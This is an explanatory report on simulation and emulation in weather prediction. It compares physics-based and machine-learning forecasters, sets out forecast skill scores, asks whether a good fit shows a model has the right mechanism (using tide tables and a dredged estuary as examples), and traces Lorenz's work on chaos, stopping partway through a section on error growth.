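# Simulation, emulation and the limits of weather prediction

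## How weather is forecast, and what simulation and emulation mean

Weather forecasting estimates the atmosphere's future state from its present one. Meteorology and nuclear physics were the two fields that pioneered computer simulation just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*. For most of the time since, the main forecasting tool has been the physics-based model, a program that solves the equations of fluid motion, heat and moisture on a grid. In the early 2020s, neural networks trained on past weather became a second tool. They don't solve those equations, yet they reached similar or better skill with a fraction of the computing power, according to the review *Machine Learning for Climate Physics and Simulations* (Lai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025).

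Weather is a good test case for the older question of whether a model that reproduces what a complex system does has also captured how the system works, because scientists know the atmosphere's governing equations well and can check every forecast within days. But the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in the 1960s that small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is useless, so even a model with exactly the right mechanism could forecast only so far ahead.

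### From observations to a forecast

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment, because nobody can measure all of it directly. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys measure conditions only at their own locations. Satellites cover the globe, but most of their instruments record radiation, from which forecasters infer temperature or humidity. All these measurements contain errors, and they leave gaps.

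Forecasters fill the gaps in their observations with an earlier forecast. In a process called data assimilation, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the leading global forecasting systems, combines the latest observations with a short-range forecast that started from the previous round of observations. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* describes the method the centre has used since 1997, four-dimensional variational assimilation. The system runs a short forecast, compares it with the observations at the times and places where instruments took them, adjusts the forecast's starting state to bring the two closer, and repeats. Because the adjustments must be consistent with physical laws, a pressure reading in one place can also correct the wind estimate somewhere else. Meteorologists call the resulting best estimate the analysis and use it as the initial condition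 of the real forecast.

From there the model calculates forward in a loop. It takes the value of every variable at one time, computes the values a short step later, and uses those to compute the next step. The equations describe continuous change in continuous air, so the program has to chop both time and space into pieces, and what it finds is an approximate solution. In the crudest version, one step is

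$$x(t+\Delta t) = x(t) + \Delta t\,F(x(t))$$

where $x$ is the full list of winds, temperatures, pressures and humidities on the grid, and $F$ is the rate of change that the physics gives for them. Suppose the air 100 km upwind is 1 °C warmer and the wind blows at 10 metres per second. The wind then brings in warmth at about 0.36 °C an hour, so a ten-minute step raises the local temperature by 0.06 °C. This transport by the air's own motion is advection. It multiplies one quantity the model is calculating (the wind) by another (the temperature gradient), and the wind transports itself in the same way. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, thought advection the most important physical process in making the weather unpredictable.

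In mid-2025, ECMWF (2025) was running its main physics-based forecast four times a day, out to 15 days, on a grid with 9 km spacing and 137 vertical levels. The grid divides the atmosphere into roughly six million columns. Each time, ECMWF ran an ensemble of 50 slightly different versions, whose spread gives an idea of the forecast's uncertainty.

A nine-kilometre grid is still too coarse to represent many individual clouds, and far too coarse for raindrops or turbulence near the ground. These affect the weather (a thunderstorm moves a great deal of heat and water upwards), so the model approximates their combined effect on each grid box with a formula called a parameterization. The Stanford encyclopedia gives cloudiness as an example. The average humidity of a grid box does not determine how much of the box is cloudy, but more humid boxes are generally cloudier, so a modeller can write a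 rule linking the two and tune its constants. Real schemes are more elaborate, and forecasters keep revising them. When ECMWF (2026) upgraded its physics-based system in May 2026, one of the main changes was a new treatment of convection and clouds, because the old one kept too much heavy rain in one place.

Parameterizations are the part of a physics-based model that relies least on physics. Lorenz warned that a formula which fits the data well may become quite poor outside the range of those data. His example was a rule, used in some climate models, that gives the Earth's reflectivity as a function of temperature. All the standard observations behind such a rule come from a warm period between ice ages, and the relation may not have held during an ice age. He also questioned whether some of these formulas should exist at all. Small eddies near the ground settle into balance with the surrounding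 wind within hours, so a modeller can roughly infer their behaviour from the wind. Large eddies take a day or two to settle, and the wind changes before they do.

### Reanalysis, and the other kind of forecaster

A reanalysis is a consistent, gap-free record of past weather. A forecasting centre makes one by running a single fixed version of its assimilation system over decades of old observations. Keeping the system fixed avoids the artificial jumps that would appear whenever the centre improved its model. The best-known reanalysis is ERA5, ECMWF's fifth, which gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940. ECMWF is now producing its successor, ERA6, as Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*.

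A reanalysis combines measurements with short forecasts from a physics-based model. Over a stretch of ocean with few instruments, its values come mostly from the forecast, corrected by whatever observations lay nearby. Developers around the world have trained their weather models on the ERA5 reanalysis, according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026). Those models have therefore learned from a blend of the real atmosphere and a simulation of it.

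A machine-learning forecasting model starts from the same kind of initial condition as a physics-based model and also moves forward in steps, commonly of six hours. But it computes each state from the last with a neural network fitted to past weather, instead of with the equations of motion and parameterizations.

### Two everyday scores

Meteorologists mostly use two numbers to compare forecasters of either kind. Both measure a forecast against the analysis for the same moment, once that moment has come.

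The root-mean-square error is the typical size of the miss. With $f_i$ for the forecast value at grid point $i$ and $o_i$ for the value that occurred,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2}$$

It comes in the units of the thing forecast, such as degrees or metres per second, and lower is better. (In practice each grid point also carries a weight, since grid points near the poles can stand for less area.)

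The anomaly correlation measures whether the forecast has the pattern right. Correlating the raw values would flatter everyone, because any forecast that is cold in winter and warm in summer will correlate well with the truth. So the calculation first subtracts the climate average $c_i$ for that place and time of year. What remains is the anomaly, the departure from normal:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{\sum_i (f_i-c_i)(o_i-c_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (f_i-c_i)^2\,\sum_i (o_i-c_i)^2}}$$

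A score of 1 means the forecast anomalies have the same pattern as the real ones, 0 means the two patterns are uncorrelated, and −1 means the forecast pattern is exactly reversed. The usual threshold for useful skill is 0.6. In its user guide, ECMWF treats forecasts that score lower as no longer useful for placing large weather systems such as highs and lows. By this standard, its single unperturbed forecast is typically useful until day 8 or 9, and its ensemble average until about day 10.

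The figure of 0.6 is a rule of thumb from experience, and no theory picks it out. Some nearby values do have an exact meaning. If the forecast anomalies are as large, on average, as the real ones, and $A$ is that typical size, then a little algebra gives

$$\text{RMSE} = A\sqrt{2(1-\text{ACC})}$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the error equals $A$, the same as predicting the climate average every day. At zero correlation, it is $\sqrt{2}\,A$, or 41% larger. ECMWF (2015) calls this the error saturation level, the upper limit that forecast errors approach at long range.

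The two scores can disagree. If a forecast has a correlation of 0.6 and we shrink all its anomalies to 60% of their size, the correlation stays at 0.6 because the pattern is the same, but the root-mean-square error drops from 0.89$A$ to 0.80$A$. The error is lower even though the forecast now has weaker storms than the real atmosphere, so a low error alone is weak evidence that a model behaves like the atmosphere.

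### What people mean by simulation and emulation

The two words in the title have caused a good deal of confusion, because different fields have nearly swapped them.

In statistics, an emulator stands in for a slow computer model, called the simulator. O'Hagan (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, describes it as "a statistical approximation of the simulator." Learning how a model responds to all its inputs can take a million runs, which would take eleven and a half days even at one second per run. Statisticians instead run the simulator a few hundred times, fit a smooth function to the results, and use that function from then on. O'Hagan says the emulator should return the known output for inputs the simulator has already run, and elsewhere give a range that realistically reflects the uncertainty.

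Climate scientists use "emulation" in much the same way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) glossary, *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, defines it as reproducing the behaviour of complex, process-based climate models by simpler means, mainly so that researchers can explore many more emission scenarios than the full models could run. Lai and colleagues widen the definition to cover models fitted to any data. They define a simulation as a physics-based model solved numerically, and emulators as "models that fit the data, bypassing solving physics-based equations". They add that people often call machine-learning weather models emulators, and the label fits under this definition.

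The literature on whole brain emulation, the proposed project of copying a particular brain into software, takes the term "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another machine's programs by reproducing its low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, write that "a simulation mimics the outward results, an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics". A footnote defines both terms formally for a system with a state $x$, a rule $f$ that updates the state, and some outputs that depend on the state. A second system simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, its update rule is $f$, apart from a relabelling of the states.

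Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep this distinction, though they acknowledge that people often use the two words interchangeably. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the brain that wrote it. They call the diary model a simulation, whereas a statistician would be more inclined to call it an emulator.

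Sandberg and Bostrom point out in a footnote that chaotic systems fail even the weaker test, because two copies with slightly different starting states eventually drift apart. By that standard, nothing could simulate the atmosphere for long, not even a perfect copy of it. With brains in mind, they suggest requiring only that the copy behave within the range expected of the original, given the same noise or chaos.

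From here on, this report uses the two terms as climate scientists do. *Simulation* means computing a system's evolution step by step from equations meant to represent its mechanism. *Emulation* means reproducing the outputs of a system, or of a simulator, with a rule fitted to examples, however that rule works internally. Calling a machine-learning forecaster an emulator therefore means only that its rule was fitted to examples. The network may still have learned something like the atmosphere's own dynamics from the data.

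Simulation and emulation are not entirely separate. O'Hagan calls the distinction between mechanistic and empirical models somewhat artificial, because nearly all mechanistic models contain equations with a form or constants fitted to data. Parameterizations are the obvious example in weather models, so a physics-based simulation contains some small emulations.

### A day's weather and the statistics of climate

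The distinction between weather and climate also affects what it means for a model to match the atmosphere. In the 1975 paper, Lorenz defined weather as the complete state of the atmosphere at a particular instant, and climate as the statistics of many such states over a long but finite span. Weather prediction is the prediction of how the state will change. Lorenz divided climatic prediction into two kinds.

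The first kind concerns how the statistics will change over time, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. Answering that doesn't require knowing the weather on any given day of that winter, but the answer does depend on current conditions. Lorenz looked to slowly changing parts of the system, above all sea surface temperature, as a basis for such forecasts. If sea surface temperature changes slowly, and if different temperatures go with different mixes of weather, a forecaster can predict something about the mix much further ahead than the weather on individual days.

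The second kind leaves out the order of events. Lorenz's example was the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A modeller can run the model at today's concentration and again at twice that, then compare the two sets of statistics, without predicting when or whether the doubling will happen. The IPCC's glossary contains a roughly similar distinction between a climate *prediction*, which starts from a particular state of the climate system and estimates its actual evolution, and a climate *projection*, which gives the response to an assumed scenario of emissions.

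Lorenz noticed that the two kinds of prediction interfere with each other. If the coming decade is predictable from the present, it is not a fair sample of the long-run climate. A ten-year model run will then reflect its starting conditions more than the effect of carbon dioxide, so the modeller needs a longer run.

Forecasts can get the statistics of the weather right with no skill at predicting the weather on a particular day. For example, a forecaster could predict each day next January by picking a past January day at random from ERA5. Leaving aside any warming since 1940, these forecasts would have the right averages and the right number of storms, and every map would be physically plausible. But their anomaly correlation would average about zero, and their root-mean-square error would be at the saturation level, 41% higher than if the forecaster had predicted the climate average every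 time.

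## Whether matching outputs shows a matching mechanism

Matching the atmosphere's behavior doesn't prove that a model has the atmosphere's mechanism, because a model without that mechanism could produce the same match. Drawing a past January day at random, for example, reproduces the atmosphere's statistics, and nobody would conclude that the method contains the mechanism. The mistake is easier to make when a model gets individual days right, a week ahead and all over the globe. Scientists do learn about mechanisms from successful predictions, so a match still counts as evidence, and how much it counts depends on what else could have produced it.

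### Same answers, different process

Cognitive scientists faced this problem early, because they could write programs that behaved like people at some task but couldn't observe the algorithm a brain uses. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, calls a theory *weakly equivalent* to the person it models if it accounts only for the inputs and outputs that experimenters observe. A *strongly equivalent* theory also describes the process that turns the inputs into the outputs. A calculator and a schoolchild both get 408 for 17 × 24, but the calculator works in binary and the child uses columns of decimal digits and a memorised times table. Sandberg and Bostrom made much the same distinction for brains.

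Pylyshyn's best example is an imaginary box with wires coming out of it. A recorder attached to the wires shows single and double electrical spikes. The double spike normally comes before the single one, and the order reverses only after two long-short signals. A program could easily reproduce this pattern, but it would reveal next to nothing about how the box works. The box transmits English in Morse code, in which one spike is *e*, two are *i*, and the two long-short signals are *c*. The pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", not from the wiring. An experimenter could discover this without opening the box by having it transmit German or French, because the pattern would disappear.

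A machine-learning forecasting model could be in a similar position. Its training data cover only a few decades, and some of the patterns it reproduces may hold for the weather of those decades rather than for the atmosphere in general.

Strong equivalence can't mean sameness in every respect, or no weather model would qualify. The air has no grid and doesn't advance in ten-minute steps. *What kind of science is simulation?* (Eason, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2007) points out that every simulation has some features meant to correspond to reality and others that the modeller assumes make no difference. A critic can challenge either assumption. Modellers assume the grid makes no difference, for example, and can check by changing its spacing and seeing whether the forecast changes. So a useful claim that a forecaster has the atmosphere's mechanism needs to specify which features match, such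 as the speed at which its winds carry heat downstream or the way a disturbance spreads through it.

### Why a good fit can't verify a model

In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system in the strict sense of showing it to be true. They wrote mainly about groundwater and geochemistry, where US agencies wanted "validated" models of a nuclear waste site, but they meant the argument to be general.

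They first distinguish closed systems from open ones. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, nothing outside the stated premises can affect the result. Their example of an open system is the statement "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." If it rains and the author is out, the statement may still have been a true account of the author's intentions, because a death in the family could have intervened. Finding the author at home working also doesn't show that it's raining, since the author may have decided to work despite beautiful weather.

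Models of nature are open in the same way. Their inputs are incomplete, their grids average out fine detail, and even the measurements depend on assumptions. When a model disagrees with observation, something is wrong, though the fault may be hard to find. Oreskes and colleagues think the modeller has a worse dilemma when the two agree, because more than one model can give the same output. Philosophers call this underdetermination. For example, the similar fauna of Africa and South America fitted the theory of continental drift, but many geologists thought land bridges between the continents explained the similarity equally well. Two wrong assumptions in a model can also cancel out, making a faulty model look correct.

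Tuning makes a match even weaker evidence of a matching mechanism. Some hydrologists adjusted a model's unknown constants to match one part of their data, then tested the model on the other part and called this test verification. The model usually failed at first, so they adjusted the constants again. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They cite a review of five studies that compared such models' predictions with what later happened. None of the predictions was accurate, and in several cases the modellers had tuned the model on records too short to contain the natural range of conditions.

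Weather forecasters are much better placed than those hydrologists because they issue forecasts several times a day, before the weather happens, and can't go back to adjust them. This rules out the worst kind of forced agreement, but it doesn't resolve underdetermination, because two quite different programs can both forecast the same day's weather correctly.

Oreskes and colleagues accept that their logic applies to every scientific hypothesis, so it can't by itself favour physics-based models over neural networks. What remains is confirmation, which comes in degrees. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. If $M$ is the claim that a model has captured the mechanism, then

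$$\frac{P(M\mid \text{fit})}{P(\text{not }M\mid \text{fit})}=\frac{P(\text{fit}\mid M)}{P(\text{fit}\mid \text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}$$

Suppose a model with the mechanism would pass a certain test 90% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds on $M$ by 18 if a model without the mechanism would pass 5% of the time, but by only about 1.1 if it would pass 80% of the time. A network with millions of adjustable numbers, trained on decades of weather to reduce its forecast errors, might well score highly on similar weather without having learned much physics, so good scores on ordinary weather are fairly weak evidence about mechanism. Oreskes and colleagues recommend testing a model in a wide variety of circumstances, including some quite unlike those of its intended use. By the formula, passing those tests is stronger evidence if a model without the mechanism would be less likely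 to pass them.

### Tide tables and a dredged river

Tide tables predict well with a method that leaves out most of the mechanism. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) predicts the height of the tide at a harbour by adding up 37 cosine curves. Apart from some astronomical corrections, the formula in NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?* amounts to

$$h(t)=H_0+\sum_{k=1}^{37} H_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi t}{T_k}-\kappa_k\right)$$

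where $H_0$ is the mean water level and each curve has a period $T_k$, an amplitude $H_k$ and a phase lag $\kappa_k$. The periods come from the motions of the Earth, Moon and Sun. The largest lunar term, M2, repeats every 12.42 hours, because the Moon moves along its orbit while the Earth turns, and a given spot takes about 24 hours and 50 minutes to catch up with it. The largest solar term, S2, repeats every 12.00 hours. The amplitudes and lags have no such derivation. NOAA fits them to water levels recorded at the harbour itself, using at least 30 days of data and preferably a year or more.

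The lunar and solar curves drift in and out of step, and they coincide once every

$$\frac{1}{1/12.00-1/12.42}\approx 355\ \text{hours}\approx 14.8\ \text{days}$$

If the lunar curve has an amplitude of 1 m and the solar curve 0.3 m, the tide's range is 2.6 m when their peaks coincide. This is called a spring tide. About a week later, the peak of one curve meets the trough of the other and the range falls to 1.4 m, which is called a neap tide.

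This calculation does not solve any equation for moving water. *Tidal Analysis and Prediction* (Parker, 2007) describes how NOAA's predecessors did the sum for decades on large brass machines, with dozens of gears and pulleys representing the separate curves. The method works very well where weather has little effect on the water level. In a set of NOAA slides, a harmonic fit to one year of data accounts for 98.2% of the variance at Boston but only 44.8% at Baltimore.

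The fitted amplitudes and lags reflect everything that happens to the tide between the open ocean and the gauge, including the effects of depth, friction, the shape of the shore and river flow. Bruce Parker warns that constants fitted during high river flow will predict high tides that are too low for the rest of the year. Dredging causes a similar but lasting problem.

Wilmington, North Carolina, lies about 47 km up the Cape Fear River estuary. Familkhalili and Talke (2016), in *The effect of channel deepening on tides and storm surge*, recovered old tide records and found that the mean range there had doubled to 1.55 m since the 1880s. The amplitude of M2, the main lunar tide, had risen from about 0.35 m to 0.65 m. Near the mouth of the estuary the range had grown by only 0.07 m since the 1920s, so a change in the ocean's tide could not be the main cause. Engineers had deepened the shipping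 channel from 7 m to 15.5 m. A tide table fitted in 1888 and never revised would still have the right periods today, but its M2 amplitude would be about half the true value. Refitting the table corrects the amplitude once new data have come in, but an engineer can't use it to predict how another two metres of dredging will change the tide.

Familkhalili and Talke also built a physics-based model, which solves the equations of flow in a smooth, idealised version of the estuary. They tuned its friction until the M2 tide matched measurements from 1976. With the same friction, and the channel's depth and width set to those of 1888 and then 2015, the model came close to the observed tides in both years. When they changed only the depth, from its 1888 value to its 1975 value, the larger daily tide grew from 0.86 m to 1.57 m. Changing the width as well added 0.11 m.

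The simplified equations also explain the result. In them, friction damps the tide in proportion to $C_d/H$, a drag coefficient divided by the depth, so doubling the depth has a similar effect to halving the drag. Ralston and colleagues (2019) give the same explanation for the upper Hudson River estuary, where the tide's amplitude has more than doubled in 150 years.

A harmonic sum and the flow model might have matched the 1976 measurements about equally well, but only the flow model contains a parameter that dredging changes.

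### When the target is another model

Statisticians who build emulators know from the start that they are leaving the mechanism out. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, treated the output of a slow computer program as if it were a draw from a random function. The statistician assumes that two similar settings of the program, $x$ and $x'$, give similar outputs, with a correlation that falls off with distance, for instance

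$$R(x,x')=\exp\left(-\sum_j \theta_j\,(x_j-x'_j)^2\right)$$

In the simplest version, after a number of runs with outputs $y$, the estimate for a new setting is

$$\hat y(x)=\mu+r(x)^{T}R^{-1}(y-\mu\mathbf{1})$$

where $\mu$ is an overall average, $r(x)$ lists the correlations between the new setting and the old ones, and the matrix $R$ holds the correlations among the old ones. The estimate goes exactly through the known runs, and between them it leans most on the nearest. Far from all of them, $r(x)$ shrinks to zero and the estimate falls back to $\mu$, whatever the simulator would have produced there. An emulator of a storm-surge model could give its flood heights very closely for any wind speed within the range of the runs, with no flow equation anywhere in it.

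The emulator's target is the simulator, so a perfect emulator would reproduce the simulator's mistakes too. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave those mistakes a term of their own. Leaving out a scaling factor, they write each measurement of the real system as

$$z_i=\eta(x_i,\theta)+\delta(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the simulator's output, $\theta$ its tunable constants, $\varepsilon_i$ the measurement error, and $\delta$ the discrepancy, the amount by which the simulator is wrong even with its best constants. Running the simulator more often reduces uncertainty about $\eta$ but not about $\delta$, which can only be learned from measurements of the real system. According to a report from the US National Academies, a prediction's uncertainty has to include the discrepancy where it is likely to matter.

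Machine-learning forecasters trained on ERA5 can inherit errors from ECMWF's physics-based model, mainly where observations are sparse. Scoring their forecasts against ERA5 would hide those errors, but comparing the forecasts directly with measurements from balloons, ships and weather stations could expose some of them.

### Matching the parts or serving the purpose

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether a model that predicts well also matches the mechanism. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, hold that a model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism that produces it, and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among those parts. In their view, a model that fails this test only describes the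 phenomenon, even if it predicts very well.

A tide table passes the test in part. Its periods correspond to real astronomical motions, so it can explain why spring tides come every 14.8 days, but nothing in it corresponds to the channel, so it can't explain why Wilmington's tides doubled. The flow model includes the channel's depth, width and drag, so it can explain the doubling. But it takes the ocean tide at its outer edge as given and doesn't include the Moon, so it can't explain the timing of spring tides. A model can therefore have the mechanism for one question about a harbour and lack it for another.

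In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that scientists already know their climate models to be false in many respects, so they should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. People can judge a tide table this way without deciding whether it is true. Boston's table is adequate for a pilot planning tomorrow's arrival in ordinary weather. Baltimore's is less adequate for that purpose, and neither is adequate for planning a dredging project.

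Much of machine learning has taken a similar attitude. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) traces it to early figures such as Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik, for whom the goal was a function that predicts well, whether or not it revealed anything about the world. Even when the aim is only prediction, Eason and colleagues want some reason to think the mechanism is plausibly realistic before trusting an output that nobody can check yet. Tide tables suggest that this is too strict, since a long record of success under steady conditions is also a good reason for trust until those conditions change.

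Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to judging models by their adequacy, because somebody has to decide what counts as adequate. At the proposed waste site, the standard was compliance with federal regulations, which didn't settle whether the regulations themselves were adequate. Oreskes and colleagues also disagreed with modellers who thought it wasteful to test a model outside its intended use and worried that such tests would lead people to reject models that were good enough for their purpose. For weather, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. People rely on forecasts most in unusual storms, so a forecasting model's purpose already includes unfamiliar conditions, and evidence about its mechanism helps to show whether it will work in them.

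### Opaque models and tuned models

Philosophers call large neural networks opaque because nobody can easily follow how they get from their inputs to their answers. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) sets out the usual worry that it is hard to extract explanations from an opaque model, or to learn from it what would have happened under different conditions.

Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it models, or "link uncertainty", limits understanding more than opacity does. One of Sullivan's examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents on a chessboard move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a mild preference can tip an integrated board into full segregation. A reader can learn from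 this how segregation could arise without knowing how the model was programmed. Whether it does arise that way depends on evidence about people, and some evidence reported by Eason and colleagues fits the model poorly. Schelling's agents are content above a fixed threshold, whereas people in surveys became gradually unhappier as the share of their own group fell. So a completely transparent model can have a doubtful link to the world. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs is opaque, but doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with disease, and Sullivan thinks such a network can add to understanding.

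By this standard, weather networks start from a strong position, because meteorologists have excellent evidence that today's winds and pressures cause tomorrow's. But a forecast score doesn't show which of those causes a particular network has learned, so explaining why it predicted a storm requires further evidence.

Defenders of machine learning can fairly reply that physics-based models are neither transparent nor purely physical. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, considers climate models partly opaque even to their developers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parameterizations get their name from the "non-physical parameters" they need. The Wilmington model also has such a parameter, for friction. Its value was rather large, and Familkhalili and Talke think it was probably compensating for marsh plants and an uneven bed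 that the model left out. A constant that compensates for whatever a model omits can easily hide the cancelling errors that worried Oreskes and colleagues.

This reply reduces the difference between the two kinds of model but doesn't remove it. The Wilmington model had only two tuned friction constants, one for the estuary and one for the continental shelf, and they still worked when the channel's depth changed. Its equations also conserve water whatever the friction is. Unless its designers build in some physics, a neural network's whole rule for turning one state into the next comes from fitting, which leaves much more of its behaviour to test.

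### Four tests that go beyond fit

The most useful tests are those that a model without the mechanism would probably fail. One is to change the inputs and see whether the outputs respond as the real system would. Dredging provided this test at Wilmington, and transmitting German provided it for the Morse box. Researchers can't alter the atmosphere and rerun the same week, so they usually alter the starting state of a physics-based model, give the network the same altered state, and compare how the disturbance travels and grows in each. Some have done this with extremely small changes. A mismatch needs some care to interpret, because the physics-based model also differs from the real atmosphere.

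Researchers can also check physical relations among the outputs. Away from the equator and above the friction near the ground, large-scale winds blow nearly along the lines of equal pressure, with a speed close to

$$V=\frac{1}{\rho f}\,\frac{\Delta p}{\Delta n}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude, and $\Delta p/\Delta n$ is the change in pressure per unit distance across the lines. With typical values of 1.2 kg per cubic metre and 0.0001 per second, a drop of 1 hectopascal over 100 km goes with a wind of about 8 metres per second. A forecast can have small errors in both pressure and wind and still break this relation. Breaking it is more informative than keeping it, because the training data already obey it and a network could learn it as one more pattern.

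Another approach is to test the network outside the range of its training data. For example, researchers can withhold the strongest storms from training and see whether the network can forecast one. Either result can mislead. If the network fails, a physics-based model may also fail there, since Lorenz's warning about formulas outside their range applies to every parameterization. A success proves less than it seems to if the storm resembles others in the training data, as even a storm that breaks all records in one region may resemble storms elsewhere.

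Finally, researchers can examine a model's parts. They can run a parameterization on its own and compare its output with field measurements. In a trained network, they can record the internal values during a forecast, look for some that track a physical quantity, and alter them to see whether the forecast changes as it should if they represent that quantity.

Psychologists have learned a surprising amount about mental mechanisms from behaviour alone. Pylyshyn describes an experiment in which Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a few letters and then say, as fast as they could, whether a new letter was among them. Response times rose in a straight line with the number of letters, which suggests that people check them one at a time. They could either stop on finding a match or check the whole list. Both procedures give the same answers, but their timing differs. If people stopped at a match,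 each extra letter should have added about twice as much time when the new letter was absent as when it was present. It added the same amount in both cases, so people apparently check the whole list every time.

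## Lorenz's two theories of error growth

Edward Lorenz published two theories of how errors in a forecast's initial condition grow, and both apply even to a perfect model. In the 1963 theory, a forecaster can always predict further ahead by measuring the starting state more accurately, though the accuracy required rises steeply. In the 1969 theory, better measurements cannot extend the forecast beyond a finite limit. Popular accounts often conflate the two theories as "the butterfly effect".

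### A rounded number and a convection model

Lorenz came to the subject through a dispute about a simple form of emulation. In the mid-1950s he took over a statistical forecasting project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and found that many statistical meteorologists thought linear regression on past weather could forecast as well as the equations of motion. According to *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961* (Lewis and Lakshmivarahan, 2024), he set out to prove them wrong. To test regression, he needed artificial weather that never repeated itself and was produced by equations he knew. He bought a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory for $47,000 and programmed a simplified atmosphere with 12 variables.

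By 1959 he had his refutation. He also got an unexpected result when he reran part of a simulation to look at it in more detail. He stopped the machine, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and started it again, but the new output looked nothing like the old. He ruled out a machine fault and realised that the numbers on the printout were rounded to three decimal places. Over about two months of simulated time, the rounding errors had grown until they dominated the output. Lorenz reasoned that if the real atmosphere behaved this way, long-range forecasting was impossible, because nobody measures the weather that accurately.

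Lorenz described the result at a forecasting symposium in Tokyo in 1960, after another meteorologist asked whether he had tried changing the starting state slightly. Jule Charney, a pioneer of computer forecasting, then asked what would happen in a system with many more variables. Lorenz took up that problem later in the decade, but first he wanted a simpler example.

He found it in 1961 on a visit to Barry Saltzman, who was modelling convection in a fluid heated from below with seven variables. One of Saltzman's runs did not settle down. Lorenz noticed that four of the variables soon became very small, so the other three were probably keeping each other going, and the next morning he was running those three at MIT. Saltzman thought the behaviour was "a quirk, nothing important". Lorenz later said he had been lucky. Saltzman had set the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its thermal conductivity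 at 10, which is about right for water. A meteorologist might well have chosen air, with a ratio of about 1, and the three equations would then have given a regular cycle that Lorenz would have had no reason to study.

### Three equations

In the notation of Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, the equations are

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=\sigma(Y-X),\qquad \frac{dY}{dt}=rX-Y-XZ,\qquad \frac{dZ}{dt}=XY-bZ$$

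$X$ is the strength of the convection, and its sign gives the direction in which the fluid turns. $Y$ is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and $Z$ measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The constant $\sigma$ is the ratio that Saltzman set at 10, $b$ depends on the shape of the convection cells, and $r$ is the strength of the heating as a multiple of the level at which convection begins. Lorenz used $\sigma=10$, $r=28$ and $b=8/3$, which are still the standard values. His $r$ is slightly above 24.74, the value at which steady convection becomes unstable.

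The products $XZ$ and $XY$ come from the advection of heat. Without such terms, a system with friction and constant heating would eventually settle into a constant response. With them, the solution spirals outward around one state of steady convection, then crosses to the other, in which the fluid turns the opposite way. It crosses back after an irregular number of loops.

Lorenz noticed that each peak in $Z$ almost completely determines the next one. When he plotted every peak against its successor, the points fell on a single curve shaped like a tent. He pointed out that an investigator who knew nothing of the equations could use this curve to make predictions. That would be emulation, and he studied its limits with an idealised version of the curve:

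$$M_{n+1}=\begin{cases}2M_n & M_n<\tfrac12\\ 2-2M_n & M_n>\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

Two sequences that start at 0.310 and 0.311 reach 0.620 and 0.622 after one step, 0.960 and 0.976 after four, and 0.640 and 0.384 after eight. The difference doubles at each step, growing from 0.001 to 0.256. As far as Lorenz could tell, the real curve is also steeper than 45 degrees everywhere, so small errors grow on it too. An investigator with a perfect copy of the curve would therefore lose track of the system just as someone solving the equations would.

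Lorenz also gave a general argument that doesn't depend on these three equations. A system whose variables stay within fixed bounds must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, the system would then approximately repeat its past forever. So if a system never settles into repetition, small differences in it must grow. Lorenz allowed for one exception, a system that becomes harder to predict the longer one waits, but thought this unlikely in real fluids. Since the atmosphere doesn't appear to repeat itself, he concluded that forecasts far enough ahead are "impossible by any method" unless the forecaster knows the present state exactly. This limit applies to neural networks as well as physics-based models.

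### The price of a longer forecast

Mathematicians call this growth of small differences sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Its usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the average exponential rate at which a very small error grows. If the error starts at $\delta_0$, then

$$\delta(t)\approx\delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

and the time before it reaches a tolerated size $\Delta$ is

$$T\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

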